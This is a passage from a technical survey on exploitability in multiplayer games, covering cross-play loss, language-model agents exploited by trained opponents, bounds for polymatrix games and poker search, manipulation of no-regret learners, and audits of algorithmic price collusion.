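In those games, the opponents could not see usernames and nobody told them they were playing an AI, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses and would have found it hard to recognise Cicero from one game to the next. Cicero also bases its messages on the moves it intends to make. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this can reveal plans an opponent could exploit, such as which territory it will attack. They added a filter to block messages that seemed likely to lower Cicero's score. A test of exploitability would let informed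 opponents play Cicero repeatedly and try to draw out its plans.

### Cross-play between separate training runs

The matches between the two DORAs are an example of cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a way to measure its effect in 2017. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired each first player with second players from the other runs. If $\bar D$ is the average total reward of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ is that of agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

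$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

The underlying problem, which they call joint policy correlation, is that each agent's strategy has come to depend on its training partner's. They measured it in three kinds of two-player game where agents see only part of a grid. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice. The agent that was hit is sent to a new location but loses no points. In gathering, the agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

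| Game | Reward with training partner | Reward with agent from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the loss was small in gathering and pathfind because those games do not require coordination. In laser tag, the loss grew with map size, as the agents saw less of what was happening.

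NashConv cannot detect this kind of loss because it tests one profile at a time. In MacQueen and Wright's coordination game, two pairs that have settled on different actions each have a NashConv of zero, but their cross-play loss is 100%.

Conversely, agents can do well in cross-play and still be exploitable. If every training run of the Prisoner's Dilemma produced two agents that always cooperated, mixing agents from different runs would not lower their scores. But each agent could still gain 0.4 by defecting, so NashConv would be 0.8. Good cross-play results show that agents from different runs are compatible, even if all of them share the same weakness.

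The formula would also show no loss between the two DORAs, because it uses the total reward, which never changes in a constant-sum game. Each player's own score has to replace the total in such games. By that measure, a lone copy of one DORA lost about half of its equal share, and a lone copy of the other lost over three-quarters.

Training against more varied partners reduces the problem. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of strategies from different levels of training. On the largest laser-tag map, the share of reward lost when playing with an agent from another run fell from 72% to 15%. The average reward with such an agent rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the reward with a partner from the same run fell only from 20.15 to 18.72.

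### Exploiting language models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) was an early test of language models in a version of Diplomacy without a single winner. Mukobi and colleagues rewarded players for investing in their own population's welfare instead of in armies, so everyone could do well by disarming. Agents built on the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, achieved high welfare together but were exploitable. Mukobi and colleagues examine one game with Germany as the exploiter and another with both France and Russia as exploiters. The second game is closer to a test of vulnerability because two players depart from the cooperative pattern at once.

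Those models are now several generations old, and later tests have used trained exploiters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Trust-and-Split, a two-player game in which both players can benefit from cooperation. A model with 7 billion parameters trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The smaller model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one. Its reward kept rising while the larger model's fell. Training against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

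In a game that is not zero-sum, the exploiter's gain can differ from the victim's loss, and here both were positive. The rise in the exploiter's reward during training is not its best-response gain, because the exploiter started out playing poorly. Measuring that gain would require comparing its final reward with what another copy of the large model would have earned in the same seat.

The same kind of learner could not exploit agents trained with Advantage Alignment. These agents cooperate with opponents who cooperate and play selfishly against those who don't, so the learner earned most by cooperating. A player who pursues only their own payoff has no reason to harm the agent here, though one willing to sacrifice payoff might still do so.

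Newer models remain predictable when they have to randomise unaided. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests this in asymmetric matching pennies, a two-player game in which one side wants the choices to match, the other wants them to differ, and the prizes are unequal. For each prompt, the test chooses an opponent's action from half of a model's replies and measures its payoff on the other half, which avoids overstating the gain. The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium:

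| Model | Gain without a randomiser | Gain with a randomiser | Upper bound with a randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% |

The last column is a confidence limit on what an opponent could gain by knowing the model's exact probabilities for each prompt. All six models became much harder to exploit when they had access to a randomiser. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the remaining gain could be zero, but the data cannot rule out gains of 14% and 18% respectively. The measure was chosen after the replies had been collected.

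Neither of these newer experiments includes a third player, so they do not measure how much several opponents together could take from a model. That amount could be larger. In the odd-one-out game, for example, a player who favours one side lets two opponents take more, and both can see from that bias which side to choose.

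## What can be certified about a multiplayer strategy?

Matches and trained exploiters can reveal a weakness in an agent but can't rule one out. Certifying a strategy requires an upper bound on what could go wrong. Nobody has found a useful bound that holds for all multiplayer games, but researchers have proved two that hold under certain conditions. MacQueen and Wright bound a player's vulnerability in games that nearly break down into separate two-player games. Li and Huang bound the harm a program can do by refining a precomputed strategy during play.

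### Games that break down into pairs

In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a two-player game of its own. A player uses the same strategy in all of these games and receives the sum of the payoffs:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{j \neq i} u_{ij}(s_i, s_j)$$

A polymatrix game is constant-sum if the two payoffs in every pairwise game add up to a constant, which may differ between pairs. Opponents in such a game gain nothing by coordinating an attack on one player, because the damage each one does depends only on its own strategy and the victim's. The most damage they can do together is the sum of the most that each can do alone.

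Offense-Defense has this structure, yet player 0 could lose 2β in the equilibrium where it relaxes. Player 1 could take β from player 0 in their pair game but would gain nothing overall. A player can therefore have a profitable deviation in a single pair game even when the whole game is in equilibrium.

MacQueen and Wright measure this with γ. A profile is γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any one pair game, counting only the payoffs from that game. ("Subgame" here means a pair's game, whereas in poker search it means the rest of the hand from some point on.) In a two-player constant-sum game, an opponent's gain is the player's loss, so each opponent can take at most γ. When player 0 relaxes in Offense-Defense, γ is β, and two opponents can take at most 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose. When player 0 defends, γ is zero and so is the possible loss.

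### The bound on vulnerability

Few games split exactly into two-player games between pairs of players. A game's distance δ from this form is the smallest number for which some constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player a payoff within δ of their payoff in the original game, whatever pure strategies the players choose.

The theorem concerns the marginal strategies of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), because self-play with low external regret leads to CCEs. For $n$ players, MacQueen and Wright prove that

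$$\text{Vul}_i \;\le\; (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

even if the opponents can do anything. The number γ has to cover every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the nearby polymatrix game. The proof goes as follows:

1. Payoffs in the nearby game differ from the real ones by at most δ, so a player who opts out of the CCE gains at most 2δ there.
2. Each payoff in the nearby game depends on one opponent at a time, so correlation between opponents doesn't affect what a fixed deviation earns. The total payoff is constant, so removing the mediator costs the players nothing overall. Their gains from deviating therefore add up to at most 2nδ, and the marginal strategies form a 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the nearby game.
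3. By the assumption about γ, no player can gain more than γ in any pair game.
4. Each opponent can therefore take at most γ from the player, and all of them together can take at most $(n-1)\gamma$.
5. Returning to the real game can change the player's original payoff by δ and the worst-case payoff by another δ, which adds 2δ.

The distance δ also bounds how much the players lose without their mediator. The marginal strategies of any CCE form a $2(n+1)\delta$-approximate Nash equilibrium of the real game.

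The bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the payoffs. In the odd-one-out game, whether player 1 pays player 2 depends on what player 3 does, so the payoffs do not separate into pairs. In the nearest constant-sum polymatrix game, every player gets −0.5 whatever they choose. The real payoffs range from −2 to 1, so δ is 1.5. No one can gain by changing strategy in the constant game, so γ is 0 and the bound is 3. This equals the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the real game, so the bound rules nothing out.

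Poker has a similar problem. Li and Huang prove that δ is at least 1 chip in three-player Kuhn poker. They fix player 3's strategy and let players 1 and 2 each choose between two strategies, which gives player 3 the following average payoffs:

| | Player 2 uses strategy a | Player 2 uses strategy b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses strategy a | 2 | −1.083 |
| Player 1 uses strategy b | −0.667 | 0.25 |

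In a polymatrix game, player 2's switch from a to b would change player 3's payoff by the same amount in both rows. Here the switch lowers the payoff by 3.083 in the first row and raises it by 0.917 in the second, a difference of 4. Changing each of the four payoffs by at most δ can remove at most 4δ of this difference, so δ must be at least 1 to make the game polymatrix.

The bound on vulnerability is then at least 2 chips. A player in this game can never lose more than 2 chips in a hand, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing against hostile opponents. Li and Huang found the same problem in two small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, where δ is about half of the largest payoff.

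### Three-player Leduc poker

Players who learn by self-play use only some of the possible strategies, and a game restricted to those strategies may be closer to polymatrix. MacQueen and Wright give the example of Bad Card, in which a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good ones. If the player with the bad card calls, that player wins the pot only if both of the others fold. This payoff depends on the other two players jointly, so it is not a sum of pairwise payoffs. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and common regret-minimising algorithms eventually stop playing strictly dominated strategies. Without those folds, the game is exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game.

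MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of the theorem for a limited set of strategies. Here δ only has to cover match-ups between players from different training runs, and γ only has to cover profiles whose strategies were learned together. But the bound holds only against opponents who use strategies from that set.

This version was tested on three-player Leduc poker in 30 experiments, each using 30 of the 900 CFR+ runs. Each of the three players' strategies could come from any of the 30 runs, which gives 27,000 match-ups. An optimisation algorithm then searched for pair games that reproduced the payoffs in these match-ups while leaving players little to gain by changing strategy within any pair.

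| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a polymatrix game, δ | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Largest gain within a pair, γ | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

With three players, the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 on average. MacQueen and Wright also evaluated the strategies against each other directly. The bound averaged 2.51 times the largest loss they measured, with a range of 1.89 to 3.05. The largest loss in a typical experiment was therefore about 0.01, similar to the most any player in these profiles could gain by deviating, which was 0.013.

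The bound was certain to hold here because the algorithm fitted δ and γ to the same match-ups in which MacQueen and Wright measured the losses. For these opponents, the bound therefore adds no assurance beyond the direct comparison. The experiment does show that δ and γ are small, which helps explain why CFR+ strategies from different runs lose little when they play each other in Leduc.

The results were much worse in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Player 1 sees whether chance has dealt A or B and sends one of two signals. Everyone gets 1 if players 2 and 3 both respond correctly, and 0 otherwise. Some runs of CFR learned opposite meanings for the signals, so players from those runs misunderstood each other, and the largest vulnerability was about 1. The best pair games the algorithm could find paid everyone 0.5 whatever happened,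 which gave a δ of 0.5 and a bound of about 1. This matches the measured vulnerability, but the same bound follows without the algorithm from the fact that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The Leduc result is limited mainly by its opponents, which were all other CFR+ strategies. None had been trained to harm the player or were colluding. Vulnerability was highest in the experiment whose strategies differed most, so a more varied group of opponents might have caused larger losses.

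*Securing Equal Share* (2024) tests several self-play methods on small symmetric games, which are the same from every player's position, and shows that the resulting strategies can do badly against other kinds of opponents. In one game with two actions, the opponents chose the first action 49% of the time and the second 51%, and never adapted. Every self-play method still had a substantial chance of settling on the first action, which loses on average against them. In another game, the self-play methods always converged to a different strategy from the one that the paper's own algorithm found. Adversarial opponents could easily exploit all the learned strategies. These games were chosen to make self-play fail, so they do not show how often it fails in general, but they do show that good results in self-play are weak evidence of how a strategy will perform against other opponents.

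MacQueen and Wright conjecture that a similar structure explains why self-play has done well in multiplayer Texas hold'em. They suggest that good players, both professionals and programs, use a part of the strategy space in which hold'em is close to a subgame-stable polymatrix game. Hold'em is too large to check this directly, so the evidence comes from Leduc poker. Even if the conjecture is right, it covers only opponents who play well in the ordinary sense. Two players who sacrifice chips to drive out a third, for example, may use strategies with a large δ.

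### Why safe search fails with three players

Li and Huang ask whether subgame resolving makes an existing strategy worse, rather than trying to certify a whole strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, a program can safely refine its existing strategy, called the blueprint. It first calculates how much the opponent would win against the blueprint from this point on, for each hand the opponent might hold. During the search, the simulated opponent can either accept that amount or play on. If the opponent gains nothing by playing on against the new strategy, they can win no more by exploiting it than by exploiting the blueprint.

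The opponent's margin is the amount the blueprint allows the opponent minus the most the opponent could get by playing on. A negative margin is a warning sign because the opponent could get more than the blueprint allows. With two players, checking the opponent's margins is enough to protect the program, because anything the program loses goes to that opponent.

With three players, payoffs can also move from one opponent to another. Li and Huang give an example in which player 1 is the program, player 2 can stay or leave, and player 3 has no choices:

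| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the blueprint action | Stays or leaves | 0, 0, 0 |
| Switches to the new action | Stays | 0, −1, +1 |
| Switches to the new action | Leaves | −1, 0, +1 |

Under the blueprint, player 1 keeps the old action, player 2 stays, and no one can gain by deviating. If the search replaces player 1's action with the new one, player 1 still gets 0, but player 2 loses 1 and could avoid the loss by leaving. The largest gain any player can get by deviating has risen from 0 to 1.

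Player 3's margin reveals the problem, but player 2's does not. Player 3's margin is −1 because player 3 now receives 1 more than under the blueprint. Player 2's margin is 0 because player 2 received 0 under the blueprint and can still get 0 by leaving. A program has to check every opponent's margin, because it would miss this problem if it checked only the player it might have harmed.

With more than two players, the standard search method also has the problem that it uses one set of hand probabilities for all opponents. An opponent deciding whether to play on needs to know how likely each combination of hands is, which depends on how everyone else has played, so the correct probabilities differ between opponents. In three-player Kuhn poker, the method produced margins as low as −0.74 when the strategy had not changed and no player could gain more than 0.0014 by deviating.

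### Four ways an update can do harm

Li and Huang instead check the new strategy after the search has finished. They prove that the largest gain after an update is at most

$$\text{largest gain before} + A + \varepsilon + \sum_q M_q + \Theta$$

where the sum covers all the opponents $q$. They also give an example for each term in which that term accounts for the entire increase.

The activation term $A$ is the most the program could add to its payoff by changing its play inside the subgame while everyone else follows the blueprint. Improving the program's play can count as harm because it comes at another player's expense, and that player may then have more reason to deviate. In Li and Huang's two-player example, where player 2 began to take the money, $A$ was 1 and the largest gain rose by 1.

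The solve error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $A$ that the search failed to gain. If the blueprint was already optimal inside the subgame and the new strategy earns 1 less, then $\varepsilon$ is 1, because the program could gain 1 by switching back to the blueprint.

The margin deficit $M_q$ adds up opponent $q$'s negative margins, each weighted by the probability that chance and the other players bring about the situation where it occurs. A large negative margin with a rare hand therefore has little effect. In the three-player example, player 3's deficit is 1 and the other terms are zero.

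The structural tax $\Theta$ is an upper bound on how much the update can change the players' total payoff. Suppose the program is indifferent between two actions, one of which lowers an opponent's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. Choosing that action gives the opponent an incentive to avoid the subgame, but no margin is negative and the program loses nothing. Only $\Theta$ accounts for this harm. $\Theta$ is zero in any constant-sum game, including poker without a house fee. With a fee of up to 10% of the pot, it reached 0.29 antes in three-player Kuhn poker, but the total payoff never changed by more than about 0.001 antes. Once the search is over, the program can calculate the actual change and use that instead.

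These four terms are enough because an opponent's best-response gain can grow in only two ways. The opponent's best-response payoff can rise, by at most that opponent's margin deficit, or the opponent's current payoff can fall. If it falls, the lost money has either gone to another player or left the game. The program can have received at most $A - \varepsilon$, each other opponent at most their own margin deficit, and at most $\Theta$ can have left the game.

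The bound for NashConv does not include $A$ or $\varepsilon$, because whatever the program collects reduces its own gain from deviating by the same amount, which offsets the effect on the others in the sum. NashConv can therefore rise by at most $\sum_q M_q + \Theta$. This makes it easier to certify, but the offsetting can hide a rise in the largest gain. In tests on 162 updates in random three-player games, 66 updates raised the largest gain but not NashConv, and none did the opposite.

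### Testing the certificate in poker

A program can use this result as a filter. After each search, it calculates the bound and keeps the blueprint if the bound exceeds a set tolerance. Li and Huang set the tolerance at 0.02 antes, and they also count an update as harmful above that threshold. They used blueprints of varying quality, including some from CFR runs of as few as 10 iterations and some with random noise added.

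Best-response resolving replaces the program's strategy in the subgame with an exact best response to the blueprint. The standard method is the two-player technique described above.

| Three-player game | Search method | Harmful without the check | Accepted by the check | Largest increase with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.007 |
| Kuhn | Standard | 29% | 41% | 0.018 |
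| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.009 |
| Leduc | Standard | 2% | 86% | 0.014 |

The check accepted no harmful updates. This follows from the theorem, so the experiment mainly tests whether the check is too strict to be useful. With the standard method, it rejected about four in ten of the harmless updates in Kuhn and one in eight in Leduc. The updates it accepted still improved the program's payoff on average.

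A simpler precaution is to move only part of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy. In Kuhn poker, moving a quarter of the way cut the share of harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but it cut the program's average improvement from 0.008 to 0.002 antes. Unlike the certificate, a partial move gives no guarantee for any particular update.

Li and Huang also tried Kuhn poker with up to six players. In the six-player game, 36% of the standard method's updates were harmful. The check rejected all of these and accepted all the others. The check took a median of 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the search.

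That comparison is little evidence of an advantage over an exact check, which took about as long as the certificate in these games. When the whole game is small enough, a program can measure the largest gain before and after the update. The certificate saves time when the subgame is a small part of the game, because computing it requires only the subgame. In another test, Li and Huang kept the subgame the same while making the whole game 64 times as large. The certificate still took 2 milliseconds, while the time for the exact check rose from 2 milliseconds to 145.

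### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate limits how much an update can increase the largest gain from deviating, but not how large that gain already is under the blueprint. If a player could gain at most 0.5 antes by deviating from the blueprint, an accepted update guarantees only that no one can gain more than 0.52. For a game like six-player hold'em, nobody knows how much a player could gain by deviating from the blueprint.

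The check is also stricter when each player's best-response gain under the blueprint is unknown. The acceptance rates above come from a version that uses these gains. That version can accept an update that gives one player more to gain, as long as another player already had more to gain. A program for full-scale poker would have to use a version without them. Of the 162 random-game updates, 143 were harmless. The version that uses the gains accepted 104 at the same tolerance, and the version without them accepted 73.

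A program that searches throughout a hand changes its strategy in every subgame it might reach, and the limit on the total increase is the sum of the tolerances for the individual updates. With a tolerance of 0.02 antes for each of 1,000 subgames, the theorem's limit would be 20 antes. The real increase would probably be far smaller. In a test with three successive updates in each of 14 small games, the typical change was about 0.00001, and it did not grow from one update to the next. But to have a meaningful guarantee for its whole strategy, a program would have to divide a single tolerance among all its subgames.

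Each calculation also assumes that everyone else still plays the blueprint. This assumption fails if six copies of a program all search during a hand, or if the opponents learned their strategies elsewhere.

A more basic limit is that the certificate covers only players who deviate alone. Suppose the blueprint for Offense-Defense has player 0 defending and the search changes this to relaxing. Nobody's payoff changes and nobody can gain by deviating alone. All four terms are zero, so the check would accept the update even with no tolerance. But player 0 could now lose 2β if the other two attack together. The change does raise the measure γ from zero to β, so in a game that splits into pairs, a program could check γ as well.

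The theorem behind Li and Huang's certificate requires exact best responses to the end of the game, so their claim that the certificate attaches directly to search programs such as Pluribus is too broad. Pluribus often stops its search early and considers four continuations from that point, which may not include an opponent's true best response. The check could then underestimate the opponent's gain and accept a harmful update. Li and Huang call extending the certificate to such searches the main open problem. Even for searches that reach the end of the hand, the best-response calculation would have to cover every legal bet size in no-limit hold'em, whereas the 27-second check was for a game with seven cards and a single possible bet.

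## Do these measures still hold when agents learn during play?

The gaps described so far apply to fixed strategies. An agent that keeps learning has no single strategy to score, because what it does later depends on what its opponents do now. An opponent can exploit such an agent by influencing what it learns. Low regret offers some protection, but how much depends on the kind of regret and on the game.

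### Exploiting a learner

Suppose the traffic light from the earlier example has failed, and one driver is a learning program that meets the same opponent every day. The opponent always goes. At first they crash and each lose 10 per day, but the program soon learns to wait. From then on, the opponent gets 1 per day and the program gets 0. If the program needs five crashes to learn, the opponent recovers its losses in another 50 days.

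The measures in earlier sections do not detect when an opponent steers a learning program into the equilibrium that gives the opponent a higher payoff. If one driver always goes and the other always waits, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so NashConv is zero. The program is the driver who waits, and its average regret also shrinks towards zero, because waiting is its best reply to an opponent who always goes.

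The usual benchmark for this kind of exploitation is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first if the other player sees it and best-responds:

$$V = \max_{x} \max_{b \in BR(x)} u_1(x, b)$$

Here $x$ is the leader's mixed strategy and $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to it, with ties broken in the leader's favour. At the traffic light, $V$ is 1. The Stackelberg value is never lower than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could commit to its equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the value of the game, by the minimax theorem.

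### What an opponent can gain by steering

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study an optimizer who repeatedly plays the same game against a learner. They prove that the optimizer can earn almost its Stackelberg value $V$ per round against any learner with low external regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with low regret can choose such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

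Against some learners, the optimizer can earn much more than this. Many common no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", which means that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Deng and colleagues show how to take advantage of this with a game like the following. The optimizer chooses the row and receives the first payoff in each cell. (In the original, a tiny number that depends on the learning algorithm takes the place of 0.01.)

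| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot get this outcome by committing to a strategy in advance. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its expected payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

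Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, with ties going in the optimizer's favour. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Optimizer's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 5, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0, −495, 0 | 0 |
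| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −495, 0, 0 | 990 |

The optimizer averages 0.99 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. It earns nothing in the first half, but its play gives the learner's action Middle such a poor payoff record that Middle takes the whole second half to recover.

The learner's external regret is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. But its swap regret is about 0.5 per round, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 495 rounds when the learner chose Right.

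Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot earn more than $V$ per round, apart from a vanishing amount, against a learner with no swap regret. If swap regret is low, each action the learner chose was close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner chose it. The optimizer could have obtained the same result by committing to that average, so it cannot have earned much more than $V$.

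Low external regret is enough for this limit to hold in constant-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. This helps explain why external regret works well as a target for two-player poker programs but protects learners less well in other games.

The limit applies only to the optimizer's winnings and does not guarantee the learner a good result. At the traffic light, a learner with no swap regret would still end up waiting every day, because the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 1.

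### More learners and larger games

The benchmark changes when an optimizer faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer earns less than its Stackelberg value against two no-regret learners. The optimizer can instead secure the correlated Stackelberg value, which assumes that the learners respond to its commitment with a correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium.

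Private information requires a smaller change. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) defines the learner's best response as a plan that specifies an action for each piece of information it might receive. With this definition, an optimizer can still secure the Stackelberg value by playing one fixed strategy, under mild conditions.

Limiting manipulation is harder in such games and in game trees because swap regret no longer has a single obvious definition. Suppose a player makes two yes-or-no decisions and says yes half the time at each. The player might be choosing between "yes, yes" and "no, no", or between "yes, no" and "no, yes". The probabilities at each decision are the same in both cases, but a rule that replaces whole plans could treat the two cases very differently.

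*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* resolves this for two-player games with a measure called profile swap regret. It starts from the average record of joint play, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t \otimes y_t$, where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the learner's and the opponent's strategies in round $t$. This record can be split into parts in many ways, each part having a weight $\lambda_k$ and a pair of strategies $x_k$ and $y_k$. Profile swap regret is what the learner could have gained by best-responding within each part, using the split that makes this gain smallest:

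$$\min_{\text{splits}} \sum_k \lambda_k \Big[\max_{x} u(x, y_k) - u(x_k, y_k)\Big]$$

An opponent cannot beat its Stackelberg value in the long run exactly when this regret vanishes. The result assumes that the learner can see the opponent's strategies. A learner that sees only what its own actions would have earned must satisfy a stricter condition.

The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that keeps profile swap regret low. Against this algorithm, in a game with $d$ dimensions, an opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ rounds. However, computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so even though developers can build a learner that resists manipulation, outsiders may be unable to verify this from the record.

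### Auditing prices for collusion

Pricing is an easier case because a seller chooses one price at a time, so ordinary swap regret applies. Regulators worry that pricing algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. US courts generally require an express agreement to hold sellers liable for collusion, and algorithms that only react to each other's prices leave no evidence of one.

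Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing sellers for low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. They argue that a seller who best-responds to the market is not colluding, whatever the other sellers do. If $p_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $c$ is the cost of each unit and $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold at price $p$, the regret is

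$$R(c) = \max_{\phi} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[(\phi(p_t) - c)\,x_t(\phi(p_t)) - (p_t - c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is a rule that replaces each price with another.

The auditor does not know how much the seller would have sold at other prices. It can estimate this only if the algorithm occasionally tries every price and records the probability of choosing each. Suppose the algorithm charges one price 5% of the time and sells 0.4 units on average when it does. The audit divides the sales in those rounds by 0.05, which gives an average of 8 units, and counts every other round as zero. The average over all rounds is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, the correct figure.

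The auditor may not know the seller's cost either, so the audit calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. It then adds a margin for sampling error and compares the total with a threshold.

An audit of external regret would miss some collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per round this way and would earn about 0.177 with the best single price, so it has no external regret. It does have swap regret, because charging 0.60 whenever it now charges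 0.66 would earn it another 0.013 per round.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that this problem can arise without private information. In its example market, one seller steers a mean-based rival into high prices, much as the optimizer steered the learner above. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both have vanishing external regret.

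Their version of the audit also allows sellers to avoid some prices. For each of these, it assumes sales as high as at the nearest lower price the seller does charge. Sales cannot rise with the price, so this is the most the seller could have sold, and missing data counts against the seller.

The audit's main practical difficulty is the amount of data it needs. With $k$ prices up to $\bar p$, a target regret of $r$, a minimum probability of $\pi$ for each price and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, it is guaranteed to work after

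$$T = 2\log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

rounds. For ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a minimum probability of 0.5% and 95% confidence, this is about 27 billion. The formula is a worst-case bound, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the 2025 paper acknowledges that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

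### High prices without threats

Economists have usually held that collusion depends on threats, such as a price war against anyone who undercuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without them. In its main model, two sellers with no costs choose prices up to 1, and the cheaper one makes the sale. A monopolist would charge 1, while equilibrium prices are close to 0. The first seller uses any algorithm with low external regret. The second draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the first does, so it cannot make threats.

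Suppose the second seller picks its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges $p$, it has the lower price with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the first seller learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 per round on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

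The second seller can do better with a distribution in which its price exceeds $p$ with probability $c/p$, for every $p$ between some number $c$ and 1. The first seller then earns $c$ at any price in this range, and a slight adjustment makes it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller earns

$$\int_c^1 p \cdot \frac{c}{p^2}\,dp = c \ln\frac{1}{c}$$

This is highest when $c = 1/e$. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay an average of $2/e$, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They also proved that both sellers earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices, although the share in the proof is much smaller.

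The second seller's distribution is its Stackelberg strategy. If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium at prices far above the competitive level.

Despite this result, the audit still works if regulators apply it to both sellers. For example, when the second seller uses uniformly random prices, it earns 0.125 per round, but it could have earned almost 0.5 by charging just under 0.5 in every round. Its regret is therefore almost 0.375 per round, and it would fail the audit. Prices in this model fall to the competitive level if both sellers have no swap regret.

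### Experiments with pricing agents

Much of the concern about pricing algorithms comes from a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They simulated markets in which sellers used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and prices then slowly rose again. However, the programs needed long training, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that the simulations did not show that such programs systematically learn to collude.

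Hartline and colleagues tested their 2025 audit on a simpler form of Q-learning that does not remember the rival's past prices. They used the market from the earlier example, with 19 possible prices and no private information, and ran it 100 times for a million rounds each:

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Highest equilibrium price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Most common price after learning | 0.60 | 0.65 |
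| Profit at the equilibrium prices | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Profit at the learned prices | 0.169 | 0.122 |

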